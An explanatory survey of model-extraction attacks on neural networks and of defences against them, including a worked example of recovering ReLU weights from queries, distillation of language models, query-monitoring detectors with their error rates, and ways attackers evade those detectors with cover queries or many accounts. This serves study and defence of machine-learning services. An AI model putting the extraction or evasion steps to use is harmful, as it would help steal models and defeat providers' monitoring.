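# Defences against neural network model extraction: inspecting queries, modifying the network, and the privacy of the client

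## Model extraction and the places where a defence can act

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model without being able to look inside it. The attacker sends the model inputs, records its answers, and uses those pairs to build a second model that behaves like the first. Theoretical work goes back to 1991 and practical attacks on spam filters to 2005, but most of the literature dates from 2016 or later, after researchers showed that they could copy models behind commercial interfaces. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviews more than a hundred papers on attacks and defences.

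A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the search for good values. Training takes data, computing time and expertise, so owners often keep the finished network on their own servers and sell its answers through a prediction service. A client sends an input over a programming interface (an API), the server runs the network, and the client pays per query. The client has black-box access, meaning that it chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but not the weights or the network's intermediate results. It usually does not know the architecture either, which is the number, type and size of the network's layers.

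Services differ in what they return for each query. A model that sorts images into ten classes, for example, computes ten raw scores. The provider may return all ten to many decimal places, convert them into probabilities and return all or only the highest few, or return only the label of the highest-scoring class. A language model returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely next words. Returning fewer numbers gives an attacker less information for copying the model, though some attacks need only the label.

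Competitors have an obvious motive for copying a model, but there is also a security motive. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) explain in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that anyone with the weights of a spam or abuse filter can easily write messages that evade it, and can sometimes reconstruct private training data, such as recognisable faces.

### What counts as a copy

"Copy" can mean several things, and a defence may prevent one kind of copy but not another. Here, f is the target model and g is the copy.

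An attacker who wants task accuracy measures success by the probability that g(x) equals the true answer, over the inputs that occur in ordinary use. The target is only a cheap source of training labels, so g does not need to reproduce its mistakes.

Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the probability over the same inputs that g(x) equals f(x), whether or not f is right. If the target misclassifies five X-rays in a hundred, a copy with full agreement misclassifies the same five. Someone planning to evade a filter needs this kind of copy because they are looking for the filter's own errors.

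Functional equivalence is much stricter. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S.

Here ε is the error allowed in the output and δ is the share of inputs on which g may exceed that error. With δ = 0 the bound holds everywhere. In their experiments S is the entire input space, every possible setting of every pixel. Nearly all of these inputs are visual static that no honest client would submit, but the copy has to match on them too. The copy can have different weights, because reordering the neurons in a layer, or doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out, leaves the function unchanged.

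There are two main ways to copy a model. In learning-based extraction, the attacker collects or generates inputs, queries the service, and trains a substitute model on the answers, often choosing each new batch of queries where the substitute is least certain. When the target is a language model, people call this distillation. The method is very general because the substitute can have any architecture. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work that used modest resources to reproduce performance close to that of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. But training on samples gives an approximation that is good near those samples, which makes it a poor way to achieve functional equivalence.

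Cryptanalytic extraction calculates a network's weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov compared this to breaking a cipher when the attacker can encrypt any message and study the result, with the weights as the secret key. Cipher designers have spent decades making sure that such attacks reveal nothing about the key. Neural networks are built to be accurate, and the three researchers would have found it "deeply surprising" if networks also happened to resist these attacks.

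### Reading weights off the answers

The standard attack relies on a property of the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, a very common component of neural networks. A ReLU neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero and is called inactive.

A network made of such neurons is piecewise linear. As long as no neuron changes state, the output is a flat, tilted surface over the inputs. The surface has a crease where a neuron switches on or off, and an input exactly on the crease is a critical point of that neuron. The creases reveal the weights because the change of slope across each one comes from a single neuron.

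A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to break by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + 6x₂) + 3·ReLU(5x₁ − x₂)

The attacker knows the shape of this formula but none of the numbers in it. To find a crease, the attacker holds x₂ at −1 and varies x₁. At x₁ = 1 the answer is 18, and a tiny step further gives a slope of 15. At x₁ = 5 the answer is 82 and the slope is 17. The slope has changed, so some neuron switched in between. The lines through those two points, 15x₁ + 3 and 17x₁ − 3, cross at x₁ = 3 with height 48. A query at (3, −1) does return 48, which indicates, barring a coincidence, that there was just one switch and it happened there. Carlini and colleagues used this intersection trick because plain interval-halving needs another query for every additional bit of precision.

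At (3, −1), the first neuron's total is 2·3 + 6·(−1) = 0, and the second neuron's is 16, so the second neuron stays active nearby. On the side where the first neuron is off, the gradient of f (its slope along each input) is (15, −3), which comes entirely from the second neuron. On the other side, the gradient is (17, 3). Subtracting (15, −3) from (17, 3) cancels the second neuron's contribution and leaves (2, 6), so the first neuron weights x₂ three times as heavily as x₁.

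A client sees answers and not gradients, but five answers are enough:

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 48.0 |
| (3.1, −1) | 49.7 |
| (2.9, −1) | 46.5 |
| (3, −0.9) | 48.3 |
| (3, −1.1) | 48.3 |

The attacker adds the answers on either side of the critical point and subtracts twice the middle one. This gives zero where the output is linear. Here it gives 0.2 along x₁ and 0.6 along x₂, so the ratio is 3 again. These values show the relative sizes of the weights but not their signs, so the attacker also steps along both inputs at once. The result is 0.8, the sum of the two values, so the weights have the same sign. If the signs were opposite, the result would have been 0.4.

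The attacker now has the neuron's signature, which is its weights and bias up to a common scale factor. The weights are in the ratio 1 to 3, and the bias is zero because the total must be zero at (3, −1). The attacker does not need to know the scale. For example, the same procedure around the second neuron's crease yields (15, −3), which fits both 3·ReLU(5x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(15x₁ − 3x₂), and these are the same function.

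The overall sign of the signature does matter. ReLU(2x₁ + 6x₂) and ReLU(−2x₁ − 6x₂) have identical creases but are switched off on opposite sides. To find the sign, the attacker moves in a direction that changes the first neuron's total but not the second's. The direction (1, 5) does this, because 5·1 − 5 = 0. Starting from (3, −1), where the answer is 48, a step forward reaches (4, 4), where the answer is 80, and a step back reaches (2, −6), where the answer is still 48. The first neuron is off at (2, −6), so the positive sign is correct. Once both neurons are known, the attacker can find the remaining output weights by solving linear equations.

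In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer completely, which lets them compute what the second layer receives for any query and attack it as if it were the first. But a search along a line finds critical points from every layer at once, and the attacker has to sort them. The 2020 attack assigned points to the current layer if they repeatedly yielded the same signature, since points from deeper layers were expected to give random-looking results. About half the neurons in the previous layer are typically inactive at any given point, so each measurement reveals only part of a signature and the attacker must combine several. Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of one part in a million in the first layer's weights became one in ten thousand by the second, enough to ruin the third, until Carlini and colleagues added a step that measures each layer again more precisely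 before moving on.

### How far the attacks have got

The largest network in the 2020 experiments had 784 inputs, one for each pixel in an image of a handwritten digit, and a single layer of 128 neurons, with about 100,000 parameters in total. Copying it took roughly three million queries and under an hour, and the copy's output differed from the original's by no more than about 4 × 10⁻⁸ anywhere in the input space. The best earlier attack on the same network used 1.2 million queries and produced a copy whose output was off by as much as 34. The deepest network in the 2020 experiments had three hidden layers (layers between input and output) and 1,110 parameters.

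These results rest on assumptions that favour the attacker. The attacker knew the architecture, could submit any input, and received the complete output computed in 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than many deployed systems use. The networks were also fully connected, so each neuron received every output of the previous layer. When a layer was wider than the one feeding it, the attacker had to find the signs by trying every combination, of which there are 2⁶⁴ for 64 neurons.

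Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed that last obstacle in 2024 with sign-recovery methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. They reported recovering a network of eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, but their experiment started from known signatures and recovered only the signs. Foerster and colleagues then ran the two stages together and found that signature recovery stalled after the third layer.

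Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) worked out why in *Navigating the Deep*. In deep layers, the attacker's equations often contain too little independent information, and solving them anyway gives a wrong signature. Critical points from deeper layers also sometimes agree with one another, contrary to the 2020 reasoning, so the attacker mistakes them for neurons of the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, the group extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each from queries alone. The copy stayed within a relative error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ on 73% of the input space. This is real progress on depth, but the networks were far too narrow for most practical uses.

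Other groups have been removing the assumptions one at a time. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) handles neurons that have a learned slope for negative inputs instead of outputting zero, including the case where the client sees only the highest few probabilities. Keeping the architecture secret has turned out to protect small networks only weakly. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) guesses a layer's width, starting at one neuron and counting up, and runs part of the extraction for each guess. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in one zero for each extra neuron, because the extra neurons contribute nothing to that layer. The test networks included one trained on handwritten digits, which had two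 hidden layers of 64 neurons each and about 55,000 parameters.

Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, slide one small grid of weights across the whole image. A recovered signature is therefore zero outside a small patch, and the size and spacing of the patches reveal the layer's design. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, combined this observation with existing attacks and recovered the architecture of every network they tried. Recovering the parameters of one network with two convolutional layers took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes in total. These networks are still only the size of teaching examples, and are variants of a digit reader from the 1990s.

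Modern language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers (these combine information from different words) with feed-forward blocks. The feed-forward blocks commonly use smooth functions such as GELU or SiLU instead of the ReLU, and smooth functions lack the creases that ReLU attacks look for. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues identified piecewise linearity as the one assumption their attack could not do without. Since then Asselineau and colleagues have extended extraction to plain stacks of layers with smooth activations, and *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) describes an approach that measures how the output curves instead of looking for creases.

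Many current language models use feed-forward blocks that multiply two learned quantities together, which the earlier attacks could not handle. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) recovered such blocks from openly available Qwen and Gemma models, and part of one from Llama. Median errors were below 1% when the target ran in high-precision arithmetic. At lower precision the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no run reproduced every stored weight.

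But Shi and Fu cut each block out of its model and queried it directly. A client of a language-model service controls only the input text and sees only the final output, with dozens of layers in between. Working out one inner block's responses from those final outputs "remains unsolved", in their words. An earlier attack used the probabilities of top-ranked words, obtained through an API, to recover a language model's last weight matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates. For attention, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives theoretical results for a simplified setting and claims no immediate practical consequences.

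As of late 2026, cryptanalytic extraction cannot recover a complete transformer behind an API. It also seems unable to recover ordinary networks that are both wide and deep, since the end-to-end results so far are for deep networks with narrow layers or wide networks with few layers. The provider of a large language model has to worry about distillation, while the owner of a small classifier that returns precise scores has to worry about both distillation and cryptanalytic extraction.

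### Where a defence can act, and how to judge it

In every extraction attack, the attacker sends a query to the network, which computes an answer and returns it. A defence can act on the query, the computation or the answer.

The provider can defend at the query by examining clients' inputs, singly or in sequence, and flagging or restricting any that look like extraction. This is query inspection, wherever the checking program runs. In the attack on the two-neuron network, the provider might notice points along a straight line, followed by a tight cluster around (3, −1). Learning-based extraction leaves no such obvious pattern and can look much like heavy use. Inspection also requires reading the queries, which private inference is designed to prevent by having the provider compute on inputs it cannot see.

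The owner can change the network's training, weights or structure so that its answers are less useful for copying. The natural aim against cryptanalytic extraction is to disrupt the measurement at the crease, for instance by making several neurons switch so close together that their contributions are hard to separate. Network modification protects the model regardless of who sends the queries or whether anyone monitors them.

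In output alteration, the provider rounds the numbers the network has computed, adds noise to them, or withholds some of them before answering the client. Combinations of defences are common. For example, a service that detects a suspicious sequence of queries may return coarser answers to that client alone.

Wherever a defence acts, it has to be shown to make copying more expensive, compared both with extracting the undefended model and with the attacker's alternative of training a rival model from scratch. If queries cost a tenth of a cent each, the three million used in the 2020 attack come to about $3,000, and a defence that only doubles that number would deter few serious competitors. The amount of computation an attack needs can be a stronger barrier, but only until someone finds a faster algorithm. The exponential search for signs looked like a natural limit on the attack for four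 years before that happened.

A defence can also make the provider's network less accurate, for example by adding constraints to its training. This loss should be measured on the same test data with and without the defence. A loss of a tenth of a percentage point may be tolerable in a photo sorter but unacceptable in a medical system.

A defence can harm honest clients even when the model stays accurate. Rounding harms those who need the exact probabilities, for example to decide which cases a person should review. Inspection harms those it wrongly flags. The false-positive rate, the share of honest queries or clients that a detector flags by mistake, is easy to underrate because attackers are rare. If ten of a service's 100,000 clients are extracting the model, a detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags one per cent of the rest will flag about a thousand honest clients, who will make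 up about 99 per cent of everyone flagged.

The hardest test of a defence is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. In the two-neuron example, an attacker who takes steps of 0.001 around the critical point needs to measure a quantity of 0.002, which is too small to recover once the answers are rounded to two decimals. With steps of 0.1 the quantity is 0.2, and the same rounding barely changes it. A defender who tested only the small step would wrongly conclude that rounding stops the attack. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar case for a published network modification in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. On six protected networks, the standard attack recovered none of the signatures in the protected layer, but it recovered all of them after they replaced its rule for assigning measurements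 to neurons.

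## Detecting extraction from a client's queries

In query inspection, a program called a detector, or monitor, scores each query or client and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The provider decides separately how to respond to an alarm, for example by blocking the account or answering less precisely.

A stateless detector judges each query by itself, while a stateful detector judges a record of each client's queries, such as the last hundred or a running summary. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) argued for keeping records because honest clients occasionally send odd queries and a single one does little to help anyone copy a model. An alarm for every odd query would also swamp the provider's security staff. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) had already proposed stateful detection against a related attack, in which someone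 alters an input until the network misclassifies it.

Extraction is likely to show up in a client's queries for two reasons. Attackers rarely have the owner's training data, so they send other data. Their programs also tend to build new queries from earlier ones, which honest clients seldom do.

The tests repeatedly use three kinds of learning-based attack. Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA) starts from a few genuine images and shifts the pixels of each one in a direction calculated from the attacker's substitute model. A Knockoff attack sends ordinary photographs from another public collection. A data-free attack starts with no images and generates artificial ones. Cryptanalytic extraction should be easier to detect than any of these because its inputs look like static and cluster around critical points, but the main tests of these detectors did not include it.

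### Patterns between queries

The best-known stateful detector, PRADA (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), uses the distances between a client's queries. For each new query, PRADA finds the nearest earlier query that the target model assigned to the same class, and adds the distance between the two to a list. For images, this is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each pixel.

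To save memory, PRADA compares each new query with a reference set for its class instead of the client's whole history. A query joins the set only if its distance from the set is above a cut-off, roughly the average distance within the set minus one standard deviation. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any value more than three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro-Wilk test to the rest. The test gives a number W between 0 and 1 that is high when the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If W is below the provider's threshold, PRADA raises an alarm.

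Distances between random points in a bounded space are close to normally distributed, and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between honest queries to follow a similar pattern. JBDA queries depart from it. The standard version of the attack moves every pixel by a tenth of its range. A handwritten digit in these experiments has 784 pixels, so a synthetic digit lies 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the image it came from, or slightly less if some pixels are already at the end of their range. Hundreds of queries at nearly the same distance produce a spike in the distribution, which lowers W.

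The tests used two image classifiers, one trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on GTSRB (German traffic signs). Thirty simulated honest clients sent 6,000 images each. On the digits, PRADA with a threshold of 0.96 gave no false alarms and caught JBDA after 120 queries and a variant with larger, randomly directed steps after 130. Both attacks began with 100 genuine images, so PRADA caught them within 20 and 30 synthetic images, respectively. It also caught an attack that sends random pixels and then searches along lines for the boundaries between classes, but only after 5,560 queries, about 560 after the line search began.

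PRADA had more difficulty with traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.87, which gave no false alarms, it caught JBDA after 430 queries but missed the variant, because the variant's large steps happened to match the natural spread of distances between traffic-sign images. At 0.94 it caught the variant after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms for a client that behaved like a self-driving car, sending a series of pictures of the same sign as the car approached it. Juuti and colleagues left this client out of the 0.1% false-positive rate they give for the higher threshold, and they accept that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting. This is a serious limitation, because self-driving cars are an obvious use for a traffic-sign classifier.

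SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner proposed in 2021, checks for repetition more directly. It uses a similarity encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers so that an image and a slightly altered version of it get similar lists. The provider trains the encoder on ordinary data and deliberately altered copies, then counts the similar pairs each account has sent. JBDA constantly creates such pairs because it makes every synthetic image by slightly altering an earlier one.

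A Knockoff attack sends very few queries that resemble each other, and *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) points out that SEAT is ineffective against natural images of this kind. *D-ADD* (2025) similarly finds that PRADA suits attacks that mix genuine seed images with synthetic ones but is insensitive to Knockoff and data-free attacks. PRADA and SEAT are therefore strongest against JBDA, which produced far less accurate copies than Knockoff in *HODA*'s tests. After 50,000 queries to a ten-class photo classifier with 94% accuracy, the Knockoff copy reached about 79% accuracy and the JBDA copy 41%.

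### How much a client has learned

A monitor can instead estimate how much of the model a client could already reconstruct. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues did this for decision trees in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017). A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests, such as "is income above 40,000?". Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. The monitor reports each client's "extraction status" as a percentage.

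One version of the monitor trains its own tree on the client's queries and the answers, as an attacker would. It then sorts a set of the owner's labelled examples with both this tree and the original. For each tree, it calculates the information gain, which is how much the sorting reduces uncertainty about the labels. The extraction status is the new tree's gain as a percentage of the original's, so gains of 0.6 and 1.5 bits respectively give a status of 40%.

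The other version needs less storage because it records only the smallest and largest value of each feature that the client has sent to each leaf. Suppose a leaf covers ages 20 to 60 and incomes from 0 to 100,000, and the client's queries to it have ranged over ages 30 to 50 and incomes from 20,000 to 70,000. They span half of each range, so the client has covered a quarter of the leaf. The monitor can reasonably count everything inside these limits as known because the leaf is itself a box, so every input within the limits reaches the same leaf. The monitor adds up the volumes of the boxes for each class, divides by the total volume of that class, and weights the result by how common the class is.

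Kesarwani and colleagues tried both versions on four models hosted by BigML, a commercial service, with data ranging from tax records to steak preferences. The status broadly followed the accuracy of the attacker's copy, although the information-gain version gave a higher figure early in one attack. They give no detection rate, false-positive rate or number of queries before an alarm, since the owner chooses the percentage that triggers a warning. An honest client who sends many queries on varied data will also reach a high percentage. Such a client could build a copy, so this is not exactly an error, but the owner cannot tell from the percentage whether the client intends to build one.

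The box method relies on the leaves of a decision tree, so it has no direct equivalent for neural networks. Training a substitute would work in principle, and Kesarwani and colleagues planned to try it, but a provider would have to keep training a network for every client.

### How unusual the queries are

Most later detectors compare the client's queries with the model's training data. Pal and colleagues' detector, VarDetect, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code (32 numbers here) and tries to rebuild the image from it. They trained the autoencoder to place codes for the training images around one point and codes for noisy versions of those images around another. The codes for attack images tend to fall nearer the noisy group, even though the autoencoder's training included no attack images.

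VarDetect keeps each client's last 100 queries and compares their codes with those of the training data. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = ‖ average of φ(a) over the client's codes − average of φ(b) over the training codes ‖

The function φ expands each code into a very long list of features, so the two averages agree only if the two sets of codes have the same distribution, not just the same mean. In practice, the calculation uses similarities between pairs of codes, so it never has to write out the lists. VarDetect raises an alarm when the MMD exceeds the provider's threshold.

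Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. The attackers sent random images, altered genuine images, or unrelated photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. VarDetect can raise its first alarm as soon as the 100-query record is full. With the threshold at 0.5, it flagged all three attacks on all three classifiers and none of the honest clients. These results show only whether each type of client was flagged, so they do not give a detection or false-positive rate. At a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect also flagged honest clients on two of the classifiers when they sent images from related classes absent from the training data, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. At 1.0, it missed the ImageNet attacker on two of the three classifiers.

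HODA, from Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, measures how hard each query is for the network to classify. A network learns to classify some images early in training and others late. The owner saves copies of the network at intervals during training, for example after epochs 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The owner later runs every query through all the copies to see when the predicted label settles, which doesn't require knowing the true label. If the copies classify an image as dog, cat, cat, cat, cat, the label settled at the second copy and the image is easy. If they classify it as dog, cat, dog, dog, cat, the label settled only at the last copy and the image is hard.

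HODA counts how many of each client's queries fall at each level of hardness and compares these counts with those for ordinary data. Images like the training data are mostly easy, while very few attack images are. The owner draws 40,000 random sequences of honest images and sets the threshold at the largest deviation among them, so calibration needs no examples of attacks. HODA stores only five or eleven integers per client, depending on the number of saved copies, but it makes five or eleven predictions for each query.

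Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested PRADA, VarDetect and HODA on the same attacks, simulating 10,000 honest clients and 10,000 attackers of each kind. These results are for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The two Knockoff attacks drew their photographs from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which are similar collections.

| Detector | Queries seen | JBDA caught | JBDA variant caught | Knockoff (CIFAR-100) caught | Knockoff (TinyImageNet) caught | Honest clients flagged |
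|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 500 | 96.7% | 94.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.7% | 16.6% | 0.15% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100% | 100% | 73.8% | 100% | 0.13% |
| HODA, 5 copies | 100 | 100% | 100% | 93.8% | 93.9% | 0.01% |
| HODA, 11 copies | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.02% |

On a 100-class version of the task, PRADA caught about 70% of the JBDA attackers after 1,000 queries and none of the Knockoff attackers. HODA with eleven copies again caught all attackers of both kinds after 100. The comparison comes from HODA's developers, who had to choose VarDetect's thresholds themselves because it has no rule for setting them. But that choice can't explain all of the gap on Knockoff attacks. At 100 queries, VarDetect's scores for Knockoff and honest clients overlapped noticeably, so no threshold could have separated them cleanly, while HODA's scores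 hardly overlapped.

SAME (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a stateless detector, so it needs no client records. A masked autoencoder hides part of the query image and rebuilds the whole from what remains. It is trained only on the owner's images, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, and a larger error makes the query more suspicious. JBDA images pass this check because they are slightly altered genuine images, which the autoencoder rebuilds well. SAME therefore adds a second network, trained to reproduce the target's answers from rebuilt images. When an image has been altered, this network's answer tends to differ from the target's. The final score is a weighted sum of the rebuilding error and this difference.

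SAME worked well on handwritten digits against Knockoff, flagging only 1.3% of honest queries when set to catch 95% of the attack's queries. For JBDA, the same detection rate meant flagging 27% of honest queries. On CIFAR-10, with attackers sending 6,000 queries, catching 95% of attack queries meant flagging 44% of honest ones for Knockoff and 57% for JBDA. Two earlier stateless methods did worse against Knockoff, flagging 61% and 73% of honest queries at the same detection rate. Xie and colleagues don't report how many queries an attacker can send before an alarm, because SAME judges each query separately.

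A detector that flags 44% of honest queries would be useless for refusing queries one at a time, but it could still be useful if the provider counted each client's flags. Over 100 queries, an honest client would collect about 44 flags, give or take five, and an attacker about 95, give or take two, so a limit of 70 would separate them almost perfectly. This only works if the detector's mistakes are independent from one query to the next. An honest hospital with an unusual scanner might have nearly all of its images flagged, and with a longer record the provider would only become more confident that the hospital was an attacker.

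### Newer detectors and language models

*FDINet* (2023) also compares queries with the training data, but uses the features that the protected network computes internally. It reports that, in tests with six attacks and four datasets, it raised an alarm after only 50 queries and detected two data-free attacks with 100% accuracy. It also looks for accounts whose queries deviate from the training data in similar ways, which suggests that one attacker controls them.

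Work from 2026 has moved to language models, where honest clients' queries vary much more than pictures of traffic signs do. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) proposes a detector for language models. Older methods may not work on text. SEAT, for example, looks for altered copies of the same image, but honest clients of language models often send the same instructions with small changes.

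*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests MMD, PRADA and SEAT side by side, scoring queries in batches of 50. It sets the thresholds on 16 honest batches, choosing those for MMD and PRADA so that about 5% of honest batches would exceed them. It then checks for false alarms on four more honest batches, so the measured false-positive rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. This setup is adequate for comparing the detectors with each other, but it cannot establish whether any of them is precise enough for a service with many clients. The tests also do not cover what language-model companies themselves use, and those companies have far more information about their clients than these tests use.

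### False alarms in a large service

With one attacker in every 10,000 clients, a false-positive rate of 1% makes nearly every alarm false, as the earlier example showed. A rate of 0.1% would be a good result in most of the tests above, but most alarms would still be false. If a service has 1,000,000 clients, of whom 100 are extracting the model, a detector with this rate that catches 99% of the attackers would flag 99 attackers and about 1,000 honest clients.

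- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are right: 99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

Ten out of eleven flagged clients are honest. Catching more attackers would barely change this, because the detector already catches 99 of the 100. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

HODA's reported rates are near that level. At a false alarm rate of 0.02%, it would wrongly flag about 200 of the million clients, and a third of its alarms would be correct. But that rate amounts to only two of the 10,000 simulated clients, far too few for a precise estimate. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also drew every honest client's queries from the same 6,000 photographs. With 100 photographs per client, each photograph appears about 167 times across the test, so the simulated clients differ from each other much less than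 real ones would.

Juuti and colleagues divided honest traffic into blocks of 50 queries and measured the false-positive rate as the share of blocks that contained an alarm, so an honest client's risk of a false alarm grows with the number of queries it sends. At 0.1% per block, a client who sends 50,000 queries, or 1,000 blocks, can expect one false alarm, and the chance of at least one is about 63% if the blocks are independent.

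Stateless detectors have the same problem, but with queries instead of clients. Xie and colleagues varied the share of attack queries in the traffic and measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged queries that are attacks, averaged over all thresholds. On CIFAR-10, average precision fell from 94% when half the queries were attacks to 51% when one in a hundred was. A commonly quoted measure of detector quality, the probability that a random attack query scores higher than a random honest one, fell only from 89% to 87%. When one query in a hundred was an attack, catching 95% of the attack queries meant flagging 61% of the honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged queries were attacks.

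### What the detectors assume

Most of these results depend on the provider knowing what honest traffic looks like. In the experiments, honest clients usually send images from the same collection as the training data. Real clients have different cameras, habits and purposes, and the examples of the approaching car and the unfamiliar traffic signs show how easily such ordinary variation can cause false alarms. Pal and colleagues suggest adding wrongly flagged images to the detector's training data, but this helps only after someone has investigated the alarm.

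The opposite problem occurs when the attacker's data resembles the owner's. 张 (2023), in *深度神经网络模型窃取检测*, a set of Chinese lecture slides on detecting model theft, describes a classifier trained to separate honest users' images from an attacker's public photographs. Its accuracy was above 90% on most targets, but only about 60% when the target's data was Caltech, a set of photographs of everyday objects that overlaps with the attacker's public set. The classifier had even been trained on examples of the attack data, which no provider could count on having.

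PRADA, SEAT, VarDetect and HODA also assume that one attacker uses one account. HODA's developers state this assumption, and expect each account to be tied to an email address or phone number. A detector that waits for 100 queries never assesses an account that stops at 99, so an attacker who needs 50,000 queries could avoid it with 506 accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that most deployed defences analyse one account at a time. It also cites SEAT's own finding that adaptive attackers needed between 3.8 and 16 times as many accounts, though whether that deters them depends on the price of an account.

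Some detectors do analyse queries across accounts. The monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues starts with the client who has learned the most, then repeatedly adds the client who would most raise the combined extraction status. In a test with ten attackers who had each sent 1,000 queries, the status was 28% for one client, 51% for three together and 69% for five. *FDINet* compares clients in pairs. But a million clients form about 500 billion pairs, and even a false-positive rate of one in a million would wrongly link about 500,000 pairs, so a provider would need other evidence to narrow the search first.

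The assumption that the developers of these detectors tested most often is that the attacker does not adapt. The simplest adaptation is to hide attack queries among harmless ones. Juuti and colleagues estimated that evading PRADA this way would take 3 to 10 extra queries for every useful one. They treated this as a lower bound because they had only calculated which distances would restore the bell curve. They had not produced images with those distances, and simple attempts with random noise failed. On the clothing classifier, VarDetect with a threshold of 0.25 caught attackers when 15% of their queries were malicious but not when 5% were. Given enough queries, HODA caught most attackers who filled 90% of their traffic with genuine images. The exception was Knockoff attacks on CIFAR-10, which it could not catch reliably even after 4,000 queries.

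These costs are modest. If 5% of the traffic is malicious, an attacker sends 20 queries for each useful one. At a tenth of a cent per query, a 100,000-query attack goes from $100 to $2,000, which is still cheap compared with building a good dataset. The attacker also needs some genuine images as cover, but a small stock may be enough, since Sadeghzadeh and colleagues let their attacker reuse the same 1,000 images.

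Attackers can also change the malicious queries themselves. Pal and colleagues gave an attacker full access to VarDetect's encoder and let it adjust images step by step to look more like training data. The attack failed at every step size they tried, although they tried only one method of adjustment. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reports that choosing less suspicious queries made a 2026 detector less effective but lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%. Accuracy falls because the most informative queries are often the most unusual. An attacker who can learn enough from ordinary queries avoids this loss, and there is a proof that some extraction cannot be detected at all.

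## Whether extraction can always be told from honest use

All these detectors look for something unusual in a client's queries, so an attacker might try to copy the model with queries that look ordinary. Whether this can always work is a question for learning theory, which studies how much a learner can find out about an unknown function from examples.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) made the link explicit. It defines extraction as an attack in which the attacker knows what kind of model the target is, sends at most q queries and produces a copy with an error of at most ε. The attack must succeed with at least a stated probability on every model of that kind. Learning theorists had long studied the same problem as learning from queries that the learner makes up, so any algorithm for it is also an extraction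 attack.

An attacker who constructs queries can need far fewer of them than one who draws them at random. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone above a secret income. An attacker who repeatedly halves the interval containing the cut-off can locate it to within a thousandth of the range in ten queries, while one who sends random incomes needs a thousand or more. But the halving, unlike the random incomes, leaves a pattern that a detector could find.

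Inspection can't protect a model that is easy to learn from ordinary queries, because the attacker can behave like an honest client. For example, if a model is a weighted sum of 50 features plus a constant, and the service returns exact values, an attacker can solve for all its parameters using almost any 51 different queries.

### What a guarantee would require

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, calls a defence observational if it tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches and stops clients who try to extract the model. Either property is easy to achieve alone, completeness by accepting every client and soundness by refusing every client.

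A model's owner can use a detector that admits only clients whose queries look like random draws from ordinary traffic, and rely on the model being too hard to learn from random examples. Karchmer shows that such hardness assumptions can give provable security.

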